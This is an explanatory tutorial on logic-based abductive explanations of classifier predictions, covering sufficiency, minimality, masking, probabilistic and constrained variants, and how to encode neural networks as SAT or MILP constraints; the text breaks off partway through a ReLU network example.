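# Logical explanations of neural-network predictions over binary features, and how to sample many distinct ones

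## What counts as a logical explanation

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a label. For example, it might take a loan application and return "refuse". Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through long chains of arithmetic on learned numbers, and reading those numbers rarely helps explain why the application was refused. Explainable AI is the field concerned with such questions. In one branch, called logic-based or formal explainability, researchers describe the classifier in logic and then look for a few features of the case whose values force the label, whatever values the other features take.

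That guarantee sets the logic-based branch apart from better-known tools such as LIME and SHAP, which rank features by estimated importance. In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva (2026) writes that most methods in the field offer no guarantee of rigour and can produce erroneous results. He helped found the logic-based branch, so his summary is partisan. Still, logical explanations differ in kind because they claim that every possible input with certain feature values gets the same label. That claim is either true or false, and for some classifiers a computer can determine which.

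### A car that brakes

Verreet, De Smet and colleagues (2024), in *EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN*, use a small example that is enough to introduce all the vocabulary. A self-driving car carries a camera. A neural network looks at each image for four things: a pedestrian (f1), a red light (f2), the car driving slowly (f3) and a crosswalk (f4). Each of these is a binary feature, a property of the input that is either true (1) or false (0). In the original system the network outputs a probability for each feature; here it is simpler to suppose that the four values are settled. A fixed rule then makes the car brake if there is a pedestrian, or a red light, or if the car is not driving slowly near a crosswalk:

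φ = f1 ∨ f2 ∨ (¬f3 ∧ f4)

The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A literal is a feature or its negation, such as f1 or ¬f3. A formula such as φ joins literals with these connectives.

An assignment gives values to features, and a complete assignment gives a value to every feature. For example, (1,1,0,1) describes a scene with a pedestrian, a red light, a car that is not driving slowly, and a crosswalk. A partial assignment leaves some features open. Verreet and colleagues mark an open feature with a question mark, so (?,?,0,1) fixes only the last two. This partial assignment can also be written as a conjunction of literals, ¬f3 ∧ f4. A complete assignment satisfies a formula if the formula is true under it, and (1,1,0,1) satisfies φ in three ways.

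The rule φ is a classifier with two labels, "brake" and "do not brake". Any classifier with binary features and a yes-or-no output computes a function of this kind, which *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) calls the decision function. This function is a table that lists the output for every combination of feature values, regardless of how the classifier arrives at that output.

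### Sufficient and minimal

Take the input v = (1,1,0,1). The car brakes. Which features of the scene were enough to make it brake?

Let κ be the decision function and X a set of features. X is sufficient for the prediction κ(v) if

for all x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

Here x ranges over all complete assignments (16 for four features). The formula means that the output stays the same whenever the features in X keep their values from this input, whatever values the other features take. A set such as {f3, f4} is shorthand for those features at their input values, so for this scene it means f3 = 0 and f4 = 1.

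The set of all four features is always sufficient, so the useful sets are those with no unnecessary features. A sufficient set is minimal if none of its strict subsets is sufficient, and an abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set. To test whether a sufficient set is minimal, it is enough to check the subsets that lack exactly one of its features. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because fixing more values only leaves fewer cases to check. So if any smaller subset is sufficient, adding features back until only one is missing gives another sufficient set.

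The input (1,1,0,1) has exactly three abductive explanations: {f1}, {f2} and {f3, f4}. We can prove this by checking all 16 subsets of the features. If f1 stays at 1, φ is true whatever values the other features take, so {f1} is sufficient. The same holds for {f2}. Both are minimal because the car can fail to brake when no feature is fixed. Ten larger sets contain f1, f2 or both. They are all sufficient, but none is minimal because each has {f1} or {f2} as a strict subset. The remaining four sets contain neither f1 nor f2.

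| Features held at their values | A scene in which the car does not brake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0,0) | not sufficient |
| f3 = 0 | (0,0,0,0) | not sufficient |
| f4 = 1 | (0,0,1,1) | not sufficient |
| f3 = 0 and f4 = 1 | there is none | sufficient, and minimal by the two rows above |

{f3, f4} is twice as long as the other two but still counts as an abductive explanation, because "minimal" means that nothing can be removed, which is a weaker requirement than being the shortest. Explanations also differ in length for an admissions classifier in the paper by Shih and colleagues. The classifier admits an applicant who has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and has a good grade average. This decision has one explanation of length two (work experience and grades) and two of length three.

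The explanations depend on the input as well as the rule. For (0,1,1,0), a slow car at a red light with no pedestrian and no crosswalk, the only remaining explanation is {f2}. Decisions not to brake also have explanations. For (0,0,1,0) there are two, {f1, f2, f3} and {f1, f2, f4}. The first consists of no pedestrian, no red light and low speed, and the second replaces low speed with the absence of a crosswalk.

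Darwiche and Hirth (2020) prove in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* that every decision has at least one explanation. The complete input is sufficient for the decision, so you can find a minimal explanation by removing features until removing any other would leave the rest insufficient. But a decision may have many minimal explanations. Shih and colleagues trained a simple probabilistic classifier to tell Republican from Democratic members of the US House of Representatives by their votes on 16 issues. For one correctly classified Republican, they found 30 minimal explanations, the shortest of which fixed nine of the 16 votes. Across all the decisions the classifier can make, there were 506 minimal explanations, which fixed between nine and 13 votes each.

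### Where the definition comes from

Two groups arrived at this definition within about a year. Shih and colleagues started from the prime implicant, a notion in logic that *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) traces to work by Quine in 1952. An implicant of a formula is a conjunction of literals that guarantees the formula is true. It is prime if removing any literal breaks this guarantee. The prime implicants of the braking formula are f1, f2 and ¬f3 ∧ f4. Shih and colleagues defined a prime-implicant explanation, or PI-explanation, as a part of the input that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take, and that contains no smaller part that does the same. To find these explanations, they compiled Bayesian network classifiers, which label a case by computing a probability, into decision diagrams, a kind of flowchart of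 tests on the features.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018; in print 2019) bases its explanations on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would account for it. Here the observation is the prediction, and the available assumptions are the input's feature values. The method requires a description of the classifier as a set of constraints and a solver that can answer queries about them, but no compiled diagram. The paper applies it to neural networks.

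Marques-Silva describes the two proposals as independent and their definitions as equivalent. They are equivalent because a minimal set of input values that entails the prediction is a prime implicant of the formula for that prediction, and one that the input contains. Darwiche and Hirth stress that an explanation has to be true of the case at hand, which a prime implicant in general need not be. The scene (1,1,0,1) has three explanations because all three prime implicants of φ fit it, whereas only f2 fits (0,1,1,0).

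Darwiche and Hirth also introduced the term "sufficient reason", so the literature now has three names for the same concept. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) discuss the three together and choose "abductive explanation", mainly to distinguish it from a contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction.

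### The other meaning of "explanation"

Verreet and colleagues use the word "explanation" differently. They work in neural probabilistic logic, a related field that attaches a logical formula to the output of a neural network and reasons with the probabilities. They define an explanation of a formula as a complete assignment that satisfies it, or more plainly, a satisfying assignment.

The braking formula has 13 satisfying assignments out of 16. It fails only when there is no pedestrian, no red light and no fast driving near a crosswalk, which is the case for (0,0,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,1,1). Verreet and colleagues count all 13 as explanations. They start from the fact that the car braked and do not know what was in front of it, so each assignment is a candidate for the scene, and they sample these candidates to train the network. In formal explainability, the same car has three explanations,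 because the scene is already known and the question is which parts of it were enough to make the car brake.

(The number 13 turns up a second time, which can confuse: 13 of the 16 subsets of features are sufficient for the input (1,1,0,1). This has to do with that particular input, which makes all four literals of φ true. The hardest test for a subset is then to flip every feature outside it, so each sufficient subset matches exactly one satisfying assignment. For (0,1,1,0) the match breaks down, and only the eight subsets that contain f2 are sufficient.)

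Verreet and colleagues interpret two sampled assignments. They read (0,1,1,0) as the car braking for a red light, which is correct because {f2} is the only abductive explanation of that scene. They read (1,0,0,1) as the car braking for a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but this reading adds information that isn't in the assignment. In that scene the car is also going too fast near a crosswalk, so there are two abductive explanations, {f1} and {f3, f4}, and the pedestrian would have been enough without a crosswalk. The four values alone don't show which of them were sufficient for the car to brake. This hardly matters for training, but someone who wanted to know why the car braked would still have to run the sufficiency test.

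The word "explanation" has an older source, Poole's *Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks* (1993), which Verreet and colleagues cite. Poole's definition is closer to the partial kind. He defines an explanation of an observation as a set of hypotheses that implies the observation, given the background facts, without contradicting them. It is minimal if no strict subset is also an explanation. One of his examples has three inverters in a row, components that turn an "on" signal into "off" and the reverse. Each may be working, shorted or blown, and a blown one always outputs "off". If the first inverter receives "off", three working inverters would output "on", but suppose the output is "off". One of Poole's minimal explanations is that the input was "off" and the third inverter is blown. The first two can each be in any of the three states, so this explanation would become nine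 if written as complete assignments. Poole's hypotheses are guesses about an unseen state, whereas an abductive explanation of a prediction takes its values from an observed input.

### Why a partial assignment, and how far to trust it

Partial assignments suit this purpose because they separate the features that matter from those that may vary, as the nine-for-one saving in Poole's example suggests. {f2} covers all eight scenes with a red light, so a reader can see that the pedestrian, the speed and the crosswalk could each have taken either value without changing the prediction. A complete assignment covers only one scene, and the reader has to work out which features matter.

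Ignatiev and colleagues test whether a partial assignment is sufficient by using a solver to search for an input that agrees with the fixed values but gets a different prediction. If no such input exists, the solver's result proves that the assignment is sufficient. Otherwise, the solver returns such an input as a counterexample. For {f4} in the braking example, it would return (0,0,1,1), a car rolling slowly past an empty crosswalk without braking.

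A logical explanation must guarantee the label for every setting of the other features. {f4} is not an explanation because, with f4 fixed at 1 and the other three features free, the car brakes in only seven of the eight possible scenes. Some methods deliberately allow such exceptions. "Anchors" are sets of feature values that make the same label highly likely when the rest vary at random. Shih and colleagues describe them as a probabilistic extension of their own notion, which requires a probability of exactly one. Masked-input explanations offer a still weaker guarantee, since they only keep a part of the input that leaves the network confident when the rest is blacked out or blurred.

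The definition can make explanations longer than necessary when some combinations of feature values never occur, because it lets open features take any value, including impossible ones. Suppose the car only drives on a test track where a crosswalk is always in view. Then f4 = 0 is impossible, and f3 = 0 is enough to make the car brake, but the explanation is still {f3, f4} because the definition also covers scenes without a crosswalk. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* relaxes the definition so that every case an implicant covers must either get the prediction or be impossible. This shortens the test-track explanation to {f3}, but someone has to know the constraints and write them down.

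A sufficient set is not always necessary. In the scene (1,1,0,1), the red light is enough to make the car brake, but the car would also have braked at green, since there is a pedestrian. Someone who sees only the red-light explanation may wrongly conclude that the car would have driven on at green. To prevent this misreading, Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with a single sufficient reason. In (0,1,1,0), the car brakes because of the red light. The word does not apply to (1,1,0,1), which has more than one sufficient reason, and a reader needs all three explanations to see this.

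By design, a logical explanation also leaves out what happens in the network's layers between input and output. The definition refers only to the decision function, so two networks with different weights and inner workings get identical explanations if their outputs agree on every input. In the braking system, the explanation leaves out the step from the camera image to the four features, so {f2} is a correct explanation of the rule's decision even if the network misclassified a neon sign as a red light.

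Logical explanations also don't measure how much each feature influences the prediction. A feature is either in the set or not, and the explanations {f1} and {f2} are not ranked against each other. Nor does an explanation show how close the prediction was to the decision threshold. For example, the admissions classifier of Shih and colleagues admits anyone whose estimated probability of admission is at least 0.5. Being a first-time applicant, passing the exam and having good grades form a sufficient set both for an applicant without work experience, whose probability is 0.61, and for one with it, whose probability is 0.997. Marques-Silva distinguishes selecting features from attributing importance to them, and counts abductive explanations as selection.

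Finally, the definition takes the features as given. {f2} is readable because someone chose "red light" as a feature. If the features were single pixels, each either dark or bright, the same definition would produce a list of pixels. That list would be equally sufficient and minimal, but of little use to a passenger who wants to know why the car stopped.

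## Choosing binary features and defining a missing feature

The braking example began with four ready-made features. Most classifiers take inputs such as ages, blood counts or pixels, which someone must first turn into yes-or-no features, and the choice of features limits what an explanation can contain. Sufficiency requires the prediction to hold "whatever values the other features take", so we must also specify which values those can be. For images, researchers often try only black, which supports a much weaker claim.

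### Where binary features come from

Some inputs are already binary, such as the yes and no votes of a member of Congress. Others are categories, such as a person's occupation. One-hot encoding turns a category into binary features by creating one feature for each possible value ("works in sales", "works in farming") and setting exactly one of them to true. An explanation can then contain "married" or "does not work in sales", and an applicant can check either against the application form. Because an explanation joins its literals with "and", it can express "works in sales or in farming" only by listing every other occupation as false.

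Thresholds turn numbers into binary features. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (Béjar, Morgado and colleagues, 2023) uses a decision tree for dengue fever that applies seven yes-or-no tests to six measurements of a patient. Two of the tests check whether the platelet count is at most 193 and whether it is at most 143. For a patient with a count of 100, an explanation over the raw measurements would fix the count at exactly 100, whereas "at most 193" covers a range of patients. With these thresholds, an explanation can't distinguish a count of 150 from one of 190. This doesn't matter for the tree, which has no test that separates them. But a neural network that takes the raw count may respond to any change in it, so the thresholds may group patients who get different predictions. The binary features then no longer determine the prediction.

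For images, a common choice is to divide the picture into regions and give each region a feature that is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a grid of 7 × 7 square patches. Other methods use superpixels, which are irregular regions found by a segmentation algorithm. An explanation over these features only lists regions, so it can show that the patches around a bird's head were enough for the prediction, but not whether the colour or the shape of the head mattered. It also can't include an absence, such as the "no pedestrian and no red light" that explained why the car did not brake, because every feature of the original image is 1.

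Human-named concepts, such as "pedestrian", give the most readable explanations. They work for the braking car because its rule depends only on the four concepts. An ordinary image classifier can also respond to other properties of the image, so two photographs may both show a pedestrian and no red light but get different labels. In that case, there is no decision function over the concepts for the sufficiency test to check. There is also no reason to expect a network to rely on concepts that people have names for. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, cite a warning that models use whatever features reduce their training error, whether or not people can understand them.

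### Four ways to leave a feature open

In the same notation as before, the abductive definition lets each open feature take any value in its domain:

for all x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

If a patient's temperature and count of neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) are both missing, the dengue tree can return "dengue likely" or "dengue probable", depending on how someone fills the gaps. If the temperature is known to be 36.3, the tree returns "dengue likely" whatever the neutrophil count, so the five known values are sufficient for that label.

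A weaker version only considers inputs within some distance ε of the original:

for all x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, and d(x, v) ≤ ε, then κ(x) = κ(v).

With binary features, the distance d can be the number of features that differ. This leaves out strange inputs far from the case at hand, but the guarantee stops at the boundary. (The value of ε also affects how long a solver takes, which comes up in the next section.)

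A third option is to fill the open features with a fixed mask b, such as black pixels or a blurred copy of the image:

κ(x) = κ(v) for the single input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for i in X and xᵢ = bᵢ otherwise.

This takes one run of the classifier and no access to its inner workings, which explains its appeal for large networks.

Finally, the open features can follow a probability distribution D, with a threshold τ such as 0.95:

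Pr[κ(x) = κ(v) given that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X] ≥ τ, where x is a random draw from D.

The any-value test is the strictest of the four, because a set that passes it also passes the others, as long as the masked and random inputs lie in the domain. Passing the others does not guarantee passing the any-value test. As an example, we can test the set {f4}, which fixes only the crosswalk, in the earlier scene (1,1,0,1), which has a pedestrian, a red light, a car that is not driving slowly and a crosswalk.

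| Values of the open features f1, f2, f3 | Scenes to check | Does {f4} pass? |
|---|---|---|
| any value | all eight with f4 = 1 | no, because the car does not brake in (0,0,1,1) |
| at most two changes from the input | seven, all except (0,0,1,1) | yes |
| mask of 0 | (0,0,0,1) | yes |
| a fair coin flip each, with τ = 0.85 | all eight, equally weighted | yes, because the car brakes in 7/8 = 0.875 of them |

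Each "yes" depends on a setting that someone chose. {f4} fails if three changes are allowed, if the mask sets f3 to 1 and the others to 0, or if the threshold is 0.9. The result also depends on the distribution. If pedestrians and red lights each appear in one scene out of ten, independently, and the car drives slowly half the time, the probability of braking at a crosswalk drops from 0.875 to 0.595.

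Using 0 as a mask is misleading because, for f3, 0 means that the car is not driving slowly, rather than that the feature's value is unknown. The mask therefore supplies the fact that the abductive explanation {f3, f4} has to include. Black pixels cause the same problem, because a black patch is still an input to the network and may look like a dark object.

The distance test has a different weakness: its explanations can be empty. No two changes to (1,1,0,1) can stop the car from braking, so with ε = 2 the empty set is sufficient and is the only minimal explanation. This correctly describes how stable the prediction is but gives a passenger no reason for it.

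### Masked-input explanations

Shitole and colleagues define what they call a minimal sufficient explanation with a fixed mask and a confidence threshold. Let p(R) be the probability that the network assigns to the original label when only region R is visible, and let p(image) be the probability for the full image. A set of patches R is a masked-input explanation if

p(R) ≥ 0.9 × p(image), and p(S) < 0.9 × p(image) for every strict subset S of R.

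If the network is 80% confident in "goldfinch" for the full image, the region must reach 72% confidence, and no smaller part of it may do so. An image can have several such regions, and the section on dissimilar explanations covers how many.

The threshold is 90% of the network's confidence in its label for the full image, so when that confidence is low, a region can count as an explanation even if the network labels it differently. For example, if the original confidence is 0.46, a region with 0.414 is enough, and another label could have a confidence of up to 0.586. This can't happen when the original confidence is above about 0.56, because 90% of it is more than half.

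Kelly and Chockler start from the label instead. Their basic definition requires a minimal set of pixels that gets the original label when the rest are masked, at any confidence. In one example, ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labels a photograph "wash basin" with a confidence of 0.6, and a very small set of its pixels gets the same label with a confidence of 0.04. Such a set is "sufficient" by definition, but the word suggests more certainty than the network has, so they add a version of the definition with a confidence threshold.

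The choice of mask also affects the result. Shitole and colleagues ran their main experiments with black patches, then tried blurred ones with VGGNet, another image classifier. Blurring let them explain more images using regions of a given size. They suspect that black patches create artificial edges that lower the network's confidence. If so, some patches in a black-mask explanation may be there only to offset this effect.

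### Why adding pixels can change the label

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "ladybug" when all but one region is blacked out. It seems safe to assume that uncovering more of the photograph won't change the label. Classifiers with this property are monotonic, and Shitole and colleagues call monotonicity a reasonable assumption. It lets them combine an image's explanations into a formula without negations, such as "patches 3 and 10, or patch 24".

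Kelly and Chockler found a counterexample. ResNet50 labels one photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and it gives the same label to a small part of the photograph against a masked background. Adding 20 more pixels from the photograph to that part (10, according to the figure's caption) changes the label to "eft", a young newt.

The braking rule can reproduce this pattern when 0 is the mask. An example is the scene (1,0,1,1), in which a car drives slowly towards a pedestrian on a crosswalk.

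- With only f4 visible, the classifier receives (0,0,0,1), and the car brakes.
- With f3 and f4 visible, it receives (0,0,1,1), and the car does not brake.
- With everything visible, it receives (1,0,1,1), and the car brakes because of the pedestrian.

{f4} is a minimal sufficient set under this mask, but it has nothing to do with why the car braked. The mask made a slow car look fast. The only abductive explanation of this scene is {f1}, the pedestrian.

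Confidence can also fall as more of an image becomes visible. For the wash basin, Kelly and Chockler found a larger region with a confidence of 0.757, compared with 0.6 for the full photograph. The network also labeled the remaining pixels "wash basin" when they were shown alone, even though adding them to the region lowered its confidence. Two examples are too few to estimate how common such reversals are, but they show that a method can't assume monotonicity.

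Saying that a region "suffices" therefore means only that the network gives this label when the region is visible and the mask covers everything else. To show that the label stays the same whatever else is visible, we would need to test every way of uncovering the remaining patches. For a region of ten patches on a 7 × 7 grid, that is 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, images. Even those tests would cover only mixtures of the original photograph and the mask, not the same ladybug on a different leaf.

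Kelly and Chockler prove that their explanations are equivalent to abductive explanations if the test covers every possible input. Their abstract states the equivalence without this condition, and their software doesn't meet it. The software ranks the pixels by estimated influence and adds them in that order to a background where every value is 0.

They also define a complete explanation as a region that is both sufficient, so the label stays the same when only the region is visible, and necessary, so the label changes when only the region is hidden. Hiding this region in the ladybug photograph changes the label to "leaf beetle". If the region must also reproduce the original confidence, it becomes much larger. Across three networks, such regions averaged about 53% of the image, compared with about 4% for regions that only had to be sufficient.

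None of this affects the any-value test, under which a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, whether or not the classifier is monotonic. The difficulty is computational. Kelly and Chockler consider abductive explanations unsuitable for image classifiers because computing them effectively, they argue, requires a monotonic or linear model. This is too strong as a general rule, since Ignatiev and colleagues computed them for neural networks without that restriction, but it is fair to doubt that solvers can handle a network as large as ResNet50.

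### Explanations that hold with high probability

An abductive explanation may have too many features for a person to take in. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, give this as the main reason to accept a few exceptions. A set of features is δ-relevant if, with those features fixed, the probability of the original label exceeds δ. When all inputs are equally likely, this probability is a ratio of two counts:

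precision(X) = (number of inputs that agree with v on X and get the label κ(v)) / (number of inputs that agree with v on X).

A probabilistic explanation is a set whose precision reaches a threshold T, while no strict subset of it does.

When exceptions are allowed, adding a feature can make a passing set fail. In the scene (1,0,1,1), {f4} again has a precision of 7/8. Fixing f3 = 1 as well leaves four scenes, and the car brakes in three of them, so the precision drops to 3/4. With T = 0.85, {f4} passes but {f3, f4} fails. The previous section's shortcut of testing minimality by removing one feature at a time therefore no longer works, because an even smaller set may pass when every set with one feature fewer fails.

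Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, settle for sets whose precision falls below a threshold T if any single feature is removed. The resulting set depends on the order of removal. In their example with three features and T = 0.7, dropping feature 3 first leads to {1, 2}, although {3} alone has a precision of exactly 0.7. The compromise seems to make little difference in practice, at least for simple models. The paper cites earlier results on decision trees in which 99.8% of the locally minimal sets were fully minimal.

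Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva trained binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all −1 or 1, to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits in black-and-white images. For 0 versus 8, abductive explanations had 28.8 pixels on average. With a threshold of 0.99, the average fell to 10.1 pixels, but the average time per explanation rose from half a second to almost six minutes, and 11 of the 100 tests timed out.

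These gains are only worth having if the probability is right. The Anchors tool estimates precision from samples. In 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, checked its estimates by counting. They trained binarized networks with about 25 neurons per layer on three datasets: whether an adult earns more than $50,000, whether a lending website grants a loan, and whether a released prisoner reoffends. For each network they wrote one formula that combined the network, the rule from Anchors and a description of the valid inputs. An approximate counter then estimated how many inputs satisfied the rule, and how many of those got the predicted label. (How such counters work belongs to the section on sampling assignments.)

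They did this for 300 random test inputs from each dataset. Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99, but the counts usually gave a lower value.

| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, nearby inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Reoffending | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Income | 0.34 | 0.20 |

"Nearby" inputs satisfied the rule and differed from the original in at most half of the remaining features. Narodytska and colleagues expected Anchors to do better on these inputs because it is designed to find rules that hold locally. It did, especially for income, but gaps of about 0.2 remained on two of the datasets.

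The paper concludes that Anchors is too optimistic. The results support this if every valid combination of features is weighted equally. But many of those combinations may describe people who don't exist, and more realistic samples would give an estimate of a different quantity, so part of the gap may come from the choice of distribution. The experiment is also old, and its networks were tiny. It still shows that a reported precision of 0.99 means little unless we know which distribution it was measured on.

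### When features constrain each other

Some combinations of feature values are impossible, often because of how the features were chosen: a platelet count of at most 143 is also at most 193, and in a one-hot encoding exactly one occupation is true. In the previous section, leaving out impossible cases shortened the test-track explanation from {f3, f4} to {f3}. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that doing so can also add unnecessary explanations.

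We can adapt one of their examples to platelet counts. Suppose the two features are "at most 143" and "at most 193", and a classifier tests only the second. A patient with a count of 100 satisfies both. If we treat the features as independent, the only explanation is "at most 193". If we exclude impossible combinations, "at most 143" is also sufficient, because it implies "at most 193". It is also minimal, so it counts as a second explanation, even though the classifier never uses that threshold.

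The number of redundant explanations can grow very quickly. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier with n binary features that simply returns the last one, fₙ. A constraint makes fₙ true exactly when at least k of the other features are true, where k is n/2 rounded down. If all features are true, {fₙ} is an explanation, but so is every set of k other features. With n = 21, that makes 184,756 redundant explanations and one useful one. (The paper prints a different formula for the total, but this is the number that follows from its description.)

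Cooper and Amgoud remove redundant explanations by comparing their coverage, where the coverage of a partial assignment is the set of possible cases that agree with it. They keep a sufficient partial assignment taken from the input only if no other such assignment covers all the same cases and more.

In their example with two features, f1 means that a person is a woman, f2 means that the person is pregnant, and the classifier returns 1 when f1 ∨ f2 holds. Under their constraint that only women can be pregnant, three cases are possible: (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). For a pregnant woman, (1,1), both {f1} and {f2} are minimal and sufficient. {f2} covers only (1,1), while {f1} also covers (1,0), so only {f1} remains. Dropping {f2} loses nothing, because the classifier returns 1 for every woman and pregnancy never changes the output. The same comparison leaves only "at most 193" for the platelets and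 only {fₙ} for the classifier with 21 features.

Sometimes two explanations cover the same cases. If a one-hot encoding has the features "male" and "female", then "male" and "not female" are interchangeable. Cooper and Amgoud add a further definition that keeps one minimal explanation from each group that covers the same cases. Without constraints, their minimal coverage-based explanations are the same as ordinary abductive explanations.

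The comparison makes the computation harder. To check ordinary sufficiency, a solver looks for one counterexample. A coverage-based explanation must also be checked against every competing explanation, which raises questions of the form "for every assignment of these variables, is there an assignment of those?" Such questions are generally believed to be harder than the ones a SAT solver answers. Someone also has to write down the constraints, which is easy for platelet thresholds, but Narodytska and colleagues point out that for images there may be no logical formula describing the valid inputs.

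Cooper and Amgoud reduce the computation by checking only the cases in a dataset. This works for any classifier, and the time for one sufficiency check is proportional to the number of cases times the number of features. But the guarantee covers only those cases. They give the example of a classifier that separates mammals from other animals. The explanation for labelling a mouse "mammal" might be "milks its young", and the explanation for labelling an eagle "not a mammal" might be "lays eggs". Both explanations can be correct for every animal in the dataset, but a platypus fits both, and the classifier can't give it both labels.

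## Encoding a neural network and finding one explanation

Cooper and Amgoud's dataset check only needs the classifier's labels for the cases in the dataset. To get a guarantee that covers every input, we have to give the solver a description of the classifier. The formula φ describes the braking rule, while a neural network is described by a list of constraints on its inputs, neurons and outputs. This encoding is exact if the constraints allow precisely the combinations of values that the network can produce.

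### A two-neuron network as clauses

Two threshold neurons can compute the braking rule. A threshold neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a fixed value, and 0 otherwise:

h = 1 when f4 − f3 ≥ 1

y = 1 when f1 + f2 + h ≥ 1

The hidden neuron h is 1 only when there is a crosswalk and the car is not driving slowly. The output y is 1 if there is a pedestrian, a red light, or h = 1, so y matches φ in all 16 scenes.

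SAT solvers usually take their input as clauses. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and the solver looks for an assignment that makes every clause true. The hidden neuron needs three clauses:

- ¬h ∨ f4
- ¬h ∨ ¬f3
- h ∨ ¬f4 ∨ f3

The first two forbid h = 1 unless f4 = 1 and f3 = 0. The third forbids h = 0 when both of those hold. The output neuron needs four:

- ¬y ∨ f1 ∨ f2 ∨ h
- y ∨ ¬f1
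- y ∨ ¬f2
- y ∨ ¬h

For each of the 16 scenes, exactly one pair of values for h and y satisfies all seven clauses, and it is the pair the network computes. Because the encoding goes neuron by neuron, its length depends on the size of the network, whereas a table of inputs and outputs would double in length with every added feature.

### Binarized networks

Binarized networks, which use only −1 and 1 for weights and signals, also have an exact encoding in clauses. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, describe how to turn each neuron into a statement about how many literals are true. In their example, a neuron has three inputs with weights 1, −1 and 1. After a rescaling step with learned constants, it outputs 1 when

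0.1 × (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) + 0.1 ≥ 0,

which simplifies to x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0. Each of the three terms is −1 or 1, so the sum reaches zero only if at least two of them are 1. If we read 1 as true and −1 as false, the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the literals x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true. This is a cardinality constraint, a condition on the number of true literals. Neurons in the other hidden layers reduce to the same form, with different literals and thresholds. The braking network's hidden neuron also fits it, since h = 1 when at least two of f4 and ¬f3 are true.

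For a neuron with three inputs, we can write the constraint as six clauses. Three of them require one true literal in every pair when the output is 1, and the other three cover the opposite case. This approach becomes hopeless for a neuron that needs half of 784 pixels to be on, because the number of subsets to list is astronomical. The usual remedy is a counter. Let s(i, j) be a new variable that is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. With ℓᵢ as the i-th literal,

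s(i, j) ⇔ s(i−1, j) ∨ (ℓᵢ ∧ s(i−1, j−1)).

The last of these variables is the neuron's output. The number of new variables is roughly the number of inputs times the threshold, or about 300,000 for a single neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392.

Besides the size of the encoding, a difficulty is that the solver often can't deduce a neuron's inputs until its output is determined. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when at least two of ¬x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true, and the solver has already set x₁ to true. If the output is determined to be 1, the solver can deduce that x₂ is false and x₃ is true. If the output is still undetermined, it can deduce nothing and has to guess. Most neurons are in this position for much of the search. Narodytska and colleagues therefore change the training so that small weights become 0, which removes inputs from the counts. They report speedups of more than 10 to 20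 times over earlier work on checking and counting problems, though they did not time explanations.

### ReLU networks

Ordinary networks have real-valued weights, and many use the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get a, then outputs y = max(a, 0). The output is either a or 0, so one yes-or-no variable z can indicate which case applies, and linear inequalities can express the rest of the computation. Mixed integer linear programming (MILP) solvers can handle this combination.

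Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, use an encoding that requires a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the sum a:

- y ≥ a
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ a − L(1 − z)
- y ≤ U·z
- z is 0 or 1

If z = 1, the first and third lines force y = a. If z = 0, the second and fourth lines force y = 0, while the third has no effect because a is never below L. Ignatiev and colleagues used a version without explicit bounds. They wrote a = y − s, with y and s both at least 0, and added two conditional constraints that set y to 0 in one case and s to 0 in the other.

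The bounds have to be correct. If U is lower than a value the neuron can reach, the constraints exclude possible inputs, and the solver may accept a false guarantee. Bounds that are too wide are safe but slow the solver down. A MILP solver typically starts by letting z take fractional values, and wide bounds make this first approximation poor, so the solver has to split more often into the cases z = 0 and z = 1. With k undecided neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of these cases. But if L is at least 0, the neuron is always on, and y = a replaces all five lines. If U is at most 0, the neuron is always off, and y = 0 replaces them.

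A small network from Gomes and colleagues shows both situations. It has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, and two hidden neurons:

p = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and q = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The two classes have scores A = p + q and B = p − q, and the network predicts the class with the higher score. Only q needs a binary variable, because x₁ − x₂ can be negative or positive (from −0.5 to 0.5), while x₁ + x₂ is always positive (from 0.2 to 1.2).

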